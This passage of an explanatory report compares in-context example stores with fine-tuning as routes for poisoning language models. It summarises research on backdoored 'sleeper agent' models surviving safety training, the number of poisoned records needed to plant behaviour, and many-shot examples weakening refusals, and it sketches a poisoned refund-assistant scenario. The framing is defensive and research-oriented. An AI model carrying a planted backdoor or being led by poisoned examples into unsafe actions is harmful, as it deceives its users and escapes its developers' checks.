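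Removing a backdoor is harder still. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that deliberately planted deception could survive safety training. Later work showed that a probe, a simple test of a model's internal activity, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to use this kind of probe to fix 16 models with backdoors by pushing their internal activity away from the bad behaviour. This worked no better than pushing in a random direction. A direction based on the actual trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a model wouldn't know the trigger.

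Restoring an older copy of the model is probably more dependable, but only if the developer knows when the poisoning happened. If the poison was in the pre-training data, no clean copy may exist. Poisoned examples in a store, by contrast, leave the model's weights unchanged, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* points out that traditional defences may therefore struggle to detect them.

### Safety training as a floor

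The best argument for fine-tuning is that it could make certain protections hold whatever the prompt contained, while the retrieved examples adjusted ordinary behaviour. This requires safety behaviour that stays the same across contexts, which current models often lack.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, proposed a training method with this aim. It presents the same underlying request in several forms. Some have answers that a program can check, such as multiple-choice questions, and serve as anchors. Others are open-ended and need a less reliable judge. The method penalises differences between the two:

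penalty = Σ (R_c − R_anchor)²,

where R_c is the model's risk, or expected failure, on open-ended form c, and R_anchor is its risk on the anchor.

An ordinary penalty for inconsistency can make the model worse at the anchor task, which it had nearly mastered. If the risk is 0.1 on the anchor and 0.5 on an open-ended form, training could close the gap by bringing both to 0.3. Wang and colleagues prevent this by treating R_anchor as a fixed target within the penalty, so that only the open-ended risk moves towards it.

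Across safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the reported improvements are 12.71% in accuracy on groups of related prompts like those in training and 33.49% in consistency on unfamiliar ones. These results are encouraging, but they combine safety with two other subjects. The safety contexts were also different formats and common jailbreak templates rather than retrieved examples. A model that still refuses when a prompt is reworded may comply after seeing five relevant demonstrations of compliance. In the many-shot experiments, training against harmful examples increased the number of examples needed to override the model's refusals, but didn't change how fast further examples weakened them.

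A similar method could use retrieved examples as one of the contexts. For the refund assistant, a developer could pair each request with a clean store, an outdated one and a poisoned one. The anchor could be a multiple-choice question about whether the assistant needs an order number before sending money.

The developer would have to choose what to hold constant, because examples are useful only if they can change the model's behaviour. The shop may want new examples to shorten the refund period from 60 days to 30, but it never wants them to remove the order-number check. Training the model to ignore its examples would protect the check but make the example store pointless. A floor is therefore best suited to a short list of rules that rarely change.

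Fine-tuning also wouldn't stop every attack. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that all the models it tested were substantially vulnerable to poisoned passages despite extensive alignment training. Refusal training does little to make a model reject a false fact in its prompt.

### The two methods compared

No known study poisons both an example store and a fine-tuning set in the same experiment. The closest is Yu and colleagues' comparison of DARD with fine-tuning, which gave both methods the same altered inputs but did not poison the examples either method used. A direct test could put the same poisoned refund cases into one assistant's example store and another's training data, then compare their answers to the same customers.

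In the table, "measured" means that at least one experiment tested the main point, and "inferred" means that the point follows from how the method works. The measured results come from different models and attacks, so they can't show which method would do better under the same attack.

| | Retrieved examples | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Who can tamper | Measured: ordinary users and people whose text an agent reads, as well as anyone who can edit the store | Inferred: anyone who can add to the training data or to the sources it comes from |
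| How much poison it takes | Measured: sometimes one record, and often 20 or fewer, though competing clean records can block the attack | Measured: about 250 documents for a simple backdoor in pre-training, and about 1,000 examples for a hidden tool call in fine-tuning |
| How widely it acts | Measured: mostly on requests that retrieve the poison, but it can spread through new records and skills | Measured: from a single trigger to many unrelated topics, often more strongly near the training data |
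| How developers find it | Measured: checks on records catch many known attacks but can miss reworded ones | Measured: audits can catch open misbehaviour, but standard questions miss behaviour that needs a cue |
| How fast they can remove it | Inferred: moments for a known record, longer for anything the agent derived from it | Inferred: as long as it takes to restore an older copy or train again |
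| What happens in a hostile context | Measured: agents often follow planted text, but the rate varies greatly between systems | Measured: refusals usually survive a few harmful examples but can weaken as the number grows |
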